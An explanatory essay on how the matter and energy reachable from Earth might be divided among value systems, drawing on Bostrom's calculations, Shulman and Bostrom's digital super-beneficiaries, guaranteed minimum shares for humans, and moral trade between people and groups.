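# Dividing the Cosmic Endowment Among Value Systems and Stakeholders

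## What the cosmic endowment is and why its size matters for sharing

The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use. If people or their successors spread beyond the solar system, someone will have to decide how to divide it among people and their values. People disagree widely about the best use of a galaxy. One person would fill it with as many happy lives as it can support, another would prefer a smaller population living very well, and a third would leave it alone. Each has a different value system, which is a ranking of possible futures that can belong to a person, a group or a moral theory. Philosophers have proposed several ways to share the endowment so that no single value system gets everything: guaranteeing small shares to values that need few resources to satisfy, trading between moral views, and bargaining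 in an imagined "moral parliament".

The decision about how to share the cosmic endowment could come early. The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the series *Better Futures*, that the first wave of settlement could capture nearly all the resources that will ever be within reach, since a star system may be easier to defend than to attack. If that wave were first come, first served, a few people who were quick and willing to grab resources might end up with almost everything. If everyone instead got an equal share but had little chance to trade, much of the endowment would go to people who have no use for it or who squander it. Some environmentalists, and some people whose main concern is to prevent suffering, might regard settlement under any rule as a catastrophe.

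### How much there is

The expansion of space limits how much of the universe we could reach. Distant galaxies are receding at an accelerating rate, so nothing that leaves Earth now, even at the speed of light, can reach those beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, and they contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

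These are upper bounds, and a real civilisation might fall far short of them. Spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light would cover a tenth of the distance and so reach a thousandth of the matter. About 98% of all matter is dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, which may be impossible to use. Ord also assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy (the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion) stays constant. If that is wrong, the bounds will need to be recalculated.

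Dividing the cosmic endowment equally among ten billion people would give each person two galaxies and at least 100 billion stars. Even a thousandth of the endowment, divided the same way, would give each person at least 100 million stars.

### What Bostrom calculated

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked what humanity loses for as long as it leaves such resources unused. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy clusters that contains the Milky Way, and took it to have roughly 10¹³ stars. To turn stars into lives he used computing power. Earlier work suggested that a planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology could draw 10⁴² operations per second from one star, and a typical estimate for the human brain was 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. The rest is multiplication and division:

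- 10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star = 10⁵⁵ operations per second
- 10⁵⁵ operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ per brain = 10³⁸ simulated human minds running at any one time

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay forgoes around 10³⁸ human lives. Bostrom rounds this to 10²⁹ lives per second.

Bostrom also gave a lower bound that counts only biological people, because not everyone accepts that a simulated mind could have a life worth counting. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, somewhat more than the Earth's present population, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at once. Every second of delay would then still mean the loss of more than ten trillion (10¹³) potential lives.

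Bostrom's argument depends only on both numbers being huge, but the gap between them also matters for sharing. Someone who counts digital lives sees room for 10²⁵ of them around a star, while someone who counts only biological lives sees room for 10¹⁰. These two people could agree on every fact of astronomy and still have very different ideas about how to use the star.

These numbers matter most under total utilitarianism, the view that the best future has the greatest sum of well-being, including that of newly created beings. Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed. An existential risk is a risk of wiping out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtailing its potential. A civilisation that succumbs to one loses the entire endowment, while a delay loses only a small part. If the resources stay usable for one billion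 years, a one-percentage-point greater chance of getting them is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom claimed that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

Ord's figures support the same conclusion, though they measure galaxies lost rather than time unused. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one five-billionth of those now reachable. At this rate, losing the first 1% would take 50 million years.

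### Whether more resources keep helping

The calculation changes under a person-affecting view, on which morality concerns benefits to people who exist or will exist anyway, and creating extra happy people does not count as a benefit. If nobody alive today will live to see much of the endowment, extinction would deprive each of the six billion people alive in 2003 of perhaps 40 years of life on average. Bostrom considered that loss broadly comparable in size to world poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk becomes one very important cause among several.

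Medicine might, however, learn to halt ageing in time for some people now alive to benefit. Bostrom thought it unwise to give this a probability below 1%. That chance gives person-affecting utilitarians a large stake in the endowment, but they want existing people to survive long enough to enjoy it, so they have to trade safety against speed. Total utilitarians choose safety whenever the two conflict.

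Bostrom (2026) returned to the person-affecting perspective, here limited to people alive today, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on when to launch AI far more capable than people. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without such AI, and another 1,400 if the launch succeeds and medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, found the exclusive focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. Bostrom states this restriction explicitly and leaves the impersonal perspective, which also considers people who may never exist, for later work.

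The 1,400 years require little of the cosmos, which matters for sharing. The gain comes from medicine, and a civilisation that never left the solar system could provide it. This leaves open whether the same people would be even better off with a galaxy each.

In 2003, Bostrom raised the question of whether more resources keep making a person better off, and left it open. Material resources seem to benefit people less and less once their basic needs are met, and he remarked that Bill Gates does not appear dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means. But future technology may offer new ways to turn resources into well-being, such as expanding a person's mental capacities or prolonging their subjective lifespan without limit. Bostrom saw no clear reason why these benefits must diminish sharply. If they do not, even a small chance of a share in the endowment is worth an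 astronomical amount to someone alive now.

He called the endowment "our great common endowment of negentropy" (negentropy is, roughly, the order that makes energy usable) but did not discuss who should hold which part. His numbers show how much is at stake, and the answer to his question about Gates matters a good deal to whether the parties can share without giving up too much.

### Satiable and linear views

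A satiable view is a value system that a small part of the available resources can satisfy almost completely. On a linear view, twice the resources is always twice as good. Total utilitarianism is the standard example, at least on the largest scales, where one region of the universe is much like another.

Suppose a satiable view can achieve 99% of its greatest possible value with just one of the 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, the same galaxy, used perfectly, achieves only one 20-billionth of the greatest possible value, or 0.000000005%. The holder of the linear view can therefore give up that galaxy and still have 99.999999995% of everything. Sharing requires a much larger sacrifice when both views are linear and have different ideals, because each galaxy that goes to one side is a full galaxy's worth of loss to the other, and no division gets both of them above half.

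These percentages depend on a definition of how good a future is. Moorhouse and MacAskill define this using gambles, with extinction set at 0 and the best feasible future for humanity at 1. On a given view, a future has the value 0.8 if it is as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. They apply this to a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or beyond it. In their illustration, views that put a ceiling on value score this future at 0.8, and a view with no ceiling scores it at 0.0001. Even the second score is too high on a linear view, since they estimate that an ideal society spread across the entire Milky Way would score only one 20-billionth.

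The argument for linear views is that each region of space contributes to total value independently. If a flourishing planet is good, another one a billion light years away is just as good, whatever happens on the first. But a linear view also implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guarantee of the common-sense utopia. Many people find that fanatical and conclude that value must be bounded, so that no future's value can exceed some fixed amount.

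A bounded view need not be satiable, though, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue. Suppose the bound applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably far larger than the part people can affect and may well contain many other civilisations, so anything humanity does changes the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the value curve is almost a straight line, so each extra galaxy adds almost as much value as the last. In practice, someone with this view will want every galaxy, just as a total utilitarian does.

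Suppose instead that the bound applies only to the difference humanity makes, and that it is low enough to reach. If the view totals good and bad things separately, with a limit on how much the good can contribute, a tiny amount of bad can spoil an enormous future. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation across 10²² stars in which one part in 10²², a single star system's worth, goes to bad ends. If the view treats good and bad symmetrically, and one good star system is enough for a mostly great future, then one bad star system is enough to bring the whole future below the halfway mark. Giving someone who holds this view their own galaxy would do little to satisfy them, because they object to what happens in everybody else's. Satisfying them would take some control over the entire endowment.

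If the view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the bound, it is easy to satisfy. But it also oddly implies that, in a future where vast quantities of good and bad balance exactly, adding one pleasant star system would raise the total from no better than extinction to nearly ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow and not very plausible range of moral views is easy to satisfy.

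That is a real difficulty for anyone hoping to settle moral disagreement with small shares, but it doesn't apply to what people want for themselves, their families and their communities. It seems likely that most of the values a small share could satisfy are of this personal kind. Some people do say they want far more for themselves. According to *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* (Landymore, 2026), the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner has said he is saving money for entire galaxies.

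### When a division benefits both sides

Whether sharing counts as a gain depends on what would happen without it. Suppose two flatmates have a spare room that stays locked unless they agree on how to use it. The locked room is their disagreement point, the outcome if they reach no deal. One wants to play the drums on Thursday evenings and the other needs a desk during office hours. Letting each use the room at those times is a Pareto improvement, a change that is better by at least one party's values and worse by nobody's. If the lease instead gives the room to the desk user whenever they cannot agree, Thursday drumming is a Pareto improvement only if the desk user doesn't mind the noise or gets something in return.

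The same reasoning applies to galaxies. Suppose two parties each have an even chance of winning all 20 billion if they reach no deal, and the loser gets nothing of value from what the winner does. The table gives each party's expected result as a percentage of what it would get from having all the galaxies.

| Parties | No deal | Deal | Result of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satiable, one linear | 50% and 50% | One galaxy to the satiable side, the rest to the linear side | 99% and 99.999999995% |
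| Two satiable | 50% and 50% | Half the galaxies each | Over 99% each |
| Two linear, with different ideals | 50% and 50% | Half the galaxies each | 50% and 50% |

The first two deals nearly double what both sides can expect. Neither side gains from the third, because on a linear view, having half the galaxies for certain is worth as much as an even chance of having them all. Two parties with linear views need some other source of gain. If fighting over the endowment would destroy a tenth of it, each can expect only 45% without a deal, so an equal split is better for both. They might also gain by trading galaxies, if each can make better use of some than the other can.

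The first row depends heavily on the even chance. If the linear side is certain to win, giving up even one galaxy is a small loss by its own values, so it is not a Pareto improvement. The reason for giving it up would have to be fairness, generosity or doubt about one's own values. That reason does not need to be very strong when the galaxy is only one 20-billionth of the whole. Even in a split of 99.99% to 0.01%, which gives away far more than one galaxy, the larger party gives up only a ten-thousandth of the whole.

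## Small guaranteed shares for humans and for values that are cheap to satisfy

One way to share the endowment is to reserve a tiny part in advance for values that need no more than that, whoever ends up controlling the rest. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) sets out three principles for dividing the gains from AI that greatly outperforms people and makes the economy vastly larger: universal benefit, epsilon-magnanimity and continuity.

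Universal benefit is the principle that everyone alive when such AI arrives, and anyone else it could harm, should get some share of the gains. The argument for it is that building the AI might kill everyone, including a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of it. She hasn't agreed to that risk, and nobody can compensate her if she dies, so fairness requires that she get something if things go well.

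Epsilon-magnanimity covers values as well as people (epsilon is the mathematical symbol for a tiny positive amount). If a tiny fraction of all resources could satisfy a value, and hardly anyone objects to that value except because of the resources it would use, it should get that fraction. This might fund a basic income, artistic projects or help for wild animals. Values that other people object to in themselves do not qualify, however few resources they need, so the principle avoids the hardest disagreements.

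The argument for small guaranteed shares is that in a rich enough world, the difference between no generosity and a little matters far more than the difference between a little and a lot. For 5% of world output to pay every human $40,000 a year at 2018's population, the economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. Or suppose one state became so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life. Whether it gave 0.1% or nothing would matter enormously, far more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%.

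Continuity requires institutions stable enough for people to rely on agreements, without wealth and power becoming needlessly concentrated or changing hands at random. The principle is partly a form of insurance, since nobody knows who will build the AI, and most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. The other two principles only guarantee minimums, so they would let a single company own everything else.

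Floors like these are cheap while the number of claimants stays small. Digital minds could change that.

### Minds that get more from the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that some computer-based minds whose interests matter morally could be super-beneficiaries, beings superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from every sacrifice than others lose, so utilitarians seem obliged to give it everything.

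Shulman and Bostrom describe nine paths to such beings. Software is quick to copy, a virtual life may need far fewer resources than a human one, and the most efficient size for a mind may be much smaller or larger than a human brain. A mind on faster hardware could live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that cut human pleasures short, or build minds capable of joys as intense as the worst torments. A mind could also have wishes that are trivially easy to satisfy (for example, that at least fourteen stars exist) or superhumanly strong ones. The ninth path is through goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, which some theories value in themselves.

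In their simplest example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life, even if the digital minds are no happier than we are.

Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020), complains that the original paper gives little evidence that digital minds would be cheaper to keep alive than humans. That seems right, though the paper does point to the falling cost of computer hardware. Bostrom's 2003 figures imply that a star could support about 10¹⁵ times as many digital lives as biological ones, but they assume planet-sized computers that nobody knows how to build.

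Mathers also objects that the first path conflates total well-being with well-being per unit of energy. If digital minds greatly outnumber humans, they may have more well-being in total, but that does not mean they get more from each unit of energy. This is a fair point about the definition, but it does not undermine the energy example. It also matters less for politics, where a larger group has claims to more income and votes however efficient each mind is.

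Those numbers could grow quickly. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, mostly digital minds researchers, AI experts, forecasters and academics in philosophy and cognitive science. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that one would exist by 2050. Respondents were also asked to assume that the first would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimate was that digital minds' combined capacity for welfare would then take five years to match that of a billion humans, and ten years to match that of a trillion. Some expected much slower growth, and the mean estimate for a billion was 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

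The respondents' median estimate was that minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would account for 7.5% of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind, and the most common answer was zero. These low estimates are more notable because the sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important. But Shulman and Bostrom count a mind with ordinary human feelings as a super-beneficiary if it needs few resources to run, and the survey does not, so the answers provide little evidence about the energy example.

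### Why equal incomes and equal votes fail humans

Suppose a government pays ten billion people a basic income of ten times what a human needs to survive. Digital minds then gain an equal claim to it, and the budget stays fixed. Once there are 90 billion digital minds, the payment covers only human subsistence. On the 120-to-1 ratio, a digital mind can live on 1/120 of that, so their numbers can keep growing until there are about 12 trillion recipients and the payment barely supports a digital mind, long after humans without other income have starved.

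Mathers replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people extra benefits because they need more, and few people consider this unfair to everyone else. Humans could get more than digital minds for the same reason. In the example, paying every recipient in proportion to their cost of living would keep humans above subsistence until there were 10.8 trillion digital minds, instead of 90 billion. That allows only about seven more doublings of the digital population, and software can double quickly, so either rule eventually needs a limit on reproduction.

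Voting raises the same problem. If the survey's median forecast meant a trillion digital voters after ten years, ten billion humans would have about 1% of the vote. They would lose control of taxes and property law, and with it any legal guarantee of their share. Digital minds could also copy themselves to win elections. Bostrom and colleagues see three options: deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify for one, or let political power go to whoever can pay for the most copies.

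The first option has an obvious moral drawback. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an AI with a mind much like an adult human's, who has no right to vote, own property or make contracts, although other people's rules govern her whole existence. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected many people to accept such treatment. Their median forecast was that, ten years after the first digital mind, 30% of citizens would favour civil rights for digital minds beyond basic protection from harm.

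A milder version would require anyone who created a new voter, whether a copy or a child, to split their own vote with it. A family of copies would never gain voting power by growing, but after ten rounds in which every member copied itself once, each would have 1/1,024 of a vote. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss weighting votes by the speed at which a mind runs. This would stop people from gaining power by making many slow, cheap copies, but it would give more power to anyone who could afford to run faster.

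Some claimants might not be conscious. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that a person is someone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI without feelings could in principle have both, though they think no current system does. They oppose giving such AIs exactly the same rights as humans, because the two differ in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to continue existing and why they cooperate.

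### The 99.99 to 0.01 split

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) All resources go to humans.
- (B) All resources go to super-beneficiaries.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" considers giving 0.01% of resources to humans and the rest to "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that gain far more wellbeing from the same resources. For a total utilitarian, this split is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. The paper suggests that from an ordinary human perspective, it may be "90+%" as desirable as giving humans everything, because total wealth would be so much greater than today's. With 20 billion galaxies to divide, the human share would be two million galaxies, or at least ten million stars for each of ten billion people.

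Mathers notes that they never explain the 90% figure, and guesses that they are relying on diminishing returns. A simple model shows roughly what the figure requires. Suppose human value equals the number of orders of magnitude by which resources exceed today's. If total resources are 10ⁿ times today's, having all of them is worth *n*. A 0.01% share is 10ⁿ⁻⁴ times today's resources and is worth *n* − 4, so humans get (*n* − 4)/*n* of the maximum.

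| How humans value resources | Value of a 0.01% share, compared with having everything |
|---|---|
| Satiable, with one galaxy providing 99% of the maximum | Over 99% |
| By orders of magnitude, with *n* = 20 | 80% |
| By orders of magnitude, with *n* = 40 | 90% |
| Linear | 0.01% |

Energy gives a rough estimate of *n*. The Sun emits about 10¹³ times as much power as humanity uses, and Bostrom and colleagues count 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars. That puts *n* between 31 and 33, which makes the human share worth 87% or 88% of the maximum. Ord's higher count of stars raises this by only about a percentage point. The model also assigns no value to today's standard of living. If that is already worth as much as ten orders of magnitude of growth, the figure rises to 90%. The claim is therefore about right for people whose gains diminish this fast, but very wrong for anyone who values resources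 linearly.

Humans might not stay easy to satisfy. Mathers points out that Bostrom himself left room for doubt about this in *Astronomical Waste*. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) mention that human wants could grow if people moved their minds onto computers and thought orders of magnitude faster. Faster thinking takes more hardware, so these people could use resources that a biological human never could.

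Bostrom and Shulman also suggest three minimum shares, and they think the case for each is weaker than for the one before. First, everyone should get at least a fantastically good life. Second, everyone should get at least a quadrillionth of all accessible resources. Third, present-day humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction, such as 10%. A quadrillionth each for ten billion people adds up to 0.001%, a tenth of the human share in C. The 10% figure is a thousand times the share in C, and total utilitarians would notice the loss.

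Suppose that, without a deal, the two sides would compete for everything and the loser would get nothing. On the orders-of-magnitude view with *n* = 31, humans should accept C unless their chance of winning everything is above 87%. Total utilitarians should accept it unless theirs is above 99.99%. Shulman and Bostrom also recommend C to people who are unsure of their own values, as a hedge against moral error.

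Humans might instead refuse to create super-beneficiaries. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that we have reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would outweigh ours. Someone with a person-affecting view might agree, since nobody is worse off for never having existed. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict person-affecting view gives us no reason to limit climate change for future generations. But, as Mathers says, someone can reject the strict view and still think it morally neutral to create happy people. That person loses little under A and would need some other reason to prefer C.

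The split also does not determine what the larger party does with its share. Shulman and Bostrom would add measures against the efficient mass production of misery, even if those measures left humans somewhat worse off.

### Keeping the deal once digital minds are the majority

A good split is easier to describe than to maintain. If digital minds ran a thousand times faster than humans, they would go through 50,000 years of history in 50 calendar years. With one war or revolution per subjective century, a human would live through 500 in that time. Even if each carried a 1% risk that humans lost their share, the chance of keeping it through all 500 would be below 1%.

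Bostrom and Shulman propose "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two parties who distrust each other could build one together, but one might hide a flaw that the other cannot find. They could instead let the less capable party design the bot and the more capable party inspect it. That fails if the less capable party cannot build a good enough bot. Humans facing much more capable digital minds might be in this position.

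An arrangement that lasts could still be unjust. Shulman and Bostrom test it with two principles. Under substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on. Ontogeny non-discrimination extends this to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Mathers notes that someone who believes only biological neurons can produce consciousness could accept the first principle and still give digital minds nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's account of personhood would avoid this problem because it does not depend on consciousness.

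Neither principle requires identical treatment. Shulman and Bostrom ask what limits we would accept for humans who had the same abilities as digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably ration births or require parents to set aside money for each child's upkeep. If people could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would probably stop them from multiplying their votes. Similar limits on digital minds therefore need not be discriminatory.

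The guaranteed share itself is harder to defend on these terms. If Bostrom's estimate of 10³⁸ simulated minds in the Virgo Supercluster alone is right, ten billion humans with 0.01% of the resources would each have about 10²⁴ times as much as each digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom compare guaranteeing humans a share to protecting minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. States also favour their own citizens over needier foreigners. But people have used similar arguments to justify oppression, and a preference for members of one's own community would include the digital minds who work in it.

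A different defence relies on group prioritarianism. Ordinary prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for worse-off individuals, but it still implies that replacing one happy human with ten happier digital minds is an improvement. Group prioritarianism gives the extra weight to worse-off groups, so the more well-being a group already has, the less another unit counts. Suppose digital minds get *k* times as much well-being from resources as humans do, and each group contributes the square root of its total well-being. If humans get a share *x*, the best division maximises √*x* + √(*k*(1 − *x*)), which gives *x* = 1/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 10,000, humans get about 0.01%, as in C.

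The match depends on the choice of *k* and of the square root, so it is less impressive than it looks. With a logarithm instead of the square root, humans get half of everything whatever the value of *k*, but their share would fall to a tenth if nine kinds of digital mind each counted as a separate group. The theory can treat futures with different groups as incomparable, so that merely splitting a group in two doesn't count as improving the world. But then the theory would not imply that creating a new group through oppression makes the world worse.

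Shulman and Bostrom also suggest making the deal stable by filling the world with happy digital minds who want to keep it. Many people would object to genetically engineering children to respect their elders' property, and this looks similar, but Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. First, programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default to leave alone. Second, they might be able to add respect for humans without causing the inner conflict that an engineered child could suffer. Even if somebody must choose a digital mind's preferences, it doesn't follow that they may choose ones that favour themselves.

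A mind's consent is also weak evidence that a deal is fair if the mind was designed to consent. Bostrom and Shulman warn in their *Propositions* that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to their treatment. They would avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created.

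## Moral trade, from two friends to whole galaxies

A guaranteed share leaves less for whoever controls the rest, so it depends on their generosity, sense of fairness or self-doubt. Moral trade doesn't require any of these, because both sides gain by their own values. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines it as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. The paper's examples involve friends and colleagues, but the same reasoning could apply to galaxies.

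Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that help people in poor countries. He doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. Neither changes the other's mind, but they agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for his cause in return for a small sacrifice, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

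Trade can also work between direct opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. An onlooker points out that their donations work against each other, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The trade can work even if they disagree about which campaign is more effective. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective, each expects the two political donations to have the same net effect as $500 for their own side. Oxfam is then the better choice if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

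Both parties must value a deal more than the disagreement point. Ord calls each party's gain over that point its "moral surplus". Sometimes no single option gives both a surplus, but a gamble does. Suppose two people could spend Sunday afternoon working separately on their own projects or working together on one of them. Each values working separately at 10, working together on their own project at 18, and working together on the other's at 8. Neither would agree to join the other's project, but a coin toss between the two projects is worth 13 to each. They could also choose one project and have its owner redirect some donations to the other person's favourite cause.

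### Trust, outsiders and bad incentives

Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to his diet when she isn't there, which Ord calls factual trust. Friends can ask each other, while strangers can show receipts or put money in escrow that they lose if they cheat.

She also needs to know that Paul would not have given up meat anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust. It is much harder to secure, because no contract can establish what Paul would have done, and he may not know himself. The longer the deal runs, the harder it is to tell, so Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest over a short period, such as a year, between people who know each other to be honest.

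A trade that both parties like may still make the world worse by everyone else's values. Ord accepts this, but thinks such harm is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade, especially since many trades will also please outsiders. His argument is reasonable for a market open to everyone, but less reassuring if some views have nobody with resources to trade on their behalf.

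If there is an objectively correct morality, trades might also make things worse by its standards. Ord answers that people's moral views probably cluster around the truth. If their views systematically tended away from it, moral education and strength of will would do harm too, and moral trade would be a small problem by comparison.

Moral trade can also create perverse incentives. Someone indifferent to animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord compares this to insurance, which makes people more careless but is still worth having. He concedes that such behaviour could cancel much of the gain in some areas, but argues that people would stop offering trades if the offers were clearly making things worse. Withholding offers works against opportunists who only want to be paid, but it is less effective against someone who has credibly committed to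 doing harm unless paid, because refusing triggers the harm.

### Whether people would accept

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), Krzysztof Pelc tested how Americans respond to deals like Rebecca and Christopher's. In his first survey experiment, 2,244 people imagined having $100 to give to a political cause and meeting someone with $100 for the opposing one. The two could agree to give their money to a charity instead, such as a children's hospital. The deal was accepted by 86.2% of participants when the causes were the Democrats and the Republicans, and by 73% when they were pro-choice and pro-life organisations.

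Pelc then tried to make the trade less appealing by replacing the charities with the conservation of public parks. He surveyed 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, and about 83% still accepted. Strong partisans, who are the most likely to have donations to cancel, were less willing than moderates, at 78% against 88%.

In the first experiment, the most common specific worry was that the other person would not keep the deal. About a quarter of respondents chose it, while 4% in the party version and 12% in the abortion version said they would be betraying their beliefs. Reading that members of Congress trade votes made people less willing to make the deal, the opposite of what Pelc had expected. The effect was stronger among people who judge actions by duty more than by results.

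These acceptance rates are high, but the money was imaginary, and preferring a children's hospital to a political party is easier than giving up meat for years. Pelc found a positive but not statistically significant association between trading and how much opponents like each other. The abstract of Pelc's *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, which describes the same two experiments, however, suggests that trading may foster political tolerance.

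A real market would be a better test. Eric Zolt built one, called Repledge, to cancel out opposing donations in the 2012 presidential election, but it never carried out a trade. Ord suspects that legal problems were the reason, since the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on Zolt's request for advice. Pelc writes that the commission eventually approved the platform, which failed for lack of money.

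### Trading galaxies

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to space. They imagine a society in which most people have common-sense values and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians take all the other reachable galaxies. Each side gets a future very close to the best possible by its own values. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill suggested that both might get 99.99% of what they would want if they controlled everything.

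Trade produces gains when people want different things. The simplest case is a difference in where they want resources. Suppose two groups each own half of the resources near Earth and half of the distant ones. The first group values all the nearby resources at 99 points and all the distant ones at 1 point, and the second group does the reverse. Each starts with 50 points. If the first group trades its distant resources for the second group's nearby ones, each ends up with 99.

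Groups can also trade across time. A group that wants to help people alive today might take extra resources now and give a patient group a larger amount later. Attitudes to risk also differ. Even a very advanced civilisation might be unable to find out in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so cautious people could keep what is safely within reach and leave the riskier resources to others. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that some groups may want particular things, such as rocky planets at the right distance from their stars or especially beautiful regions of space.

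They also expect superintelligent AI to make trading easier by finding good deals and enforcing contracts, which would largely solve the problem of factual trust. Counterfactual trust might remain difficult, since an agreement to leave a galaxy alone could last for billions of years, and the other side might never have wanted the galaxy.

Two groups with linear views and different targets have much less to offer each other, because both want as much as possible of every resource. Their best hope is a hybrid good, a use of resources that serves both views better than splitting the resources would. If one group values only bliss and the other mainly wisdom, they might create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. When the groups have equal resources, a split gives each 50% of its maximum, so a hybrid benefits both only if it is more than half as good as the ideal by each group's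 standards. Even a perfect hybrid could only double what each group gets.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he doubts such hybrids will be common. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best would need a kind of life that scores over 50% by both their standards, and he suspects the very best experiences are far better than those that fall slightly short. Views that look alike may be the hardest to combine. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Either could make a better deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

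How much people with a linear view can achieve depends heavily on how much they own before they trade. As a rough guess, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that altruists who make up one in a thousand people might make up one in a hundred of those with linear preferences of any kind. Many of the others might want more copies of themselves, or galaxies to collect.

These arguments about moral convergence and trade have made MacAskill more optimistic about the future. He once put its expected value, given survival, at less than 1% of the best possible. He moved closer to 10% after encountering some of the arguments, then settled on 5–10% after studying them in more depth. These figures are judgements, not calculations, but the increase is at least fivefold. His current estimate still implies that, in expectation, at least 90% of the possible value will go unrealised.

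### When one person's utopia is another's nightmare

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar division with more layers. Resources near Earth serve everyday values, such as raising children and going to parties, while distant galaxies and the far future serve more exotic ones, such as maximising total well-being. The innermost layer is today's world without atrocities such as factory farming and extreme poverty. The middle layers contain much longer lives, virtual worlds and non-human minds, and the outermost contain whatever best satisfies abstract moral theories.

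Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine different groups making a deal, while the essay begins with one person who holds both everyday and exotic values and could satisfy each at 99%. Its author finds this future attractive but unlikely. It would require an efficient allocation of resources (75%), comparable influence for everyday and exotic values (50%), everyday values that stay focused on what is near (45%) and an arrangement that lasts (30%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%.

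One reader objected that some people's utopias are abhorrent to others. For example, someone who sees wild nature as full of suffering and someone who finds life under AI management torture could not both be content, however much space separated them. The author replied that people who worry most about suffering in nature usually care about scale, so distant galaxies would matter far more to them than Earth. The author had no good answer for someone who cares only whether there is any suffering on Earth, but thought this view was rare. Contested holy sites are a more common problem. At the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, for example, some Jews want to rebuild a temple and Muslims already have a mosque.

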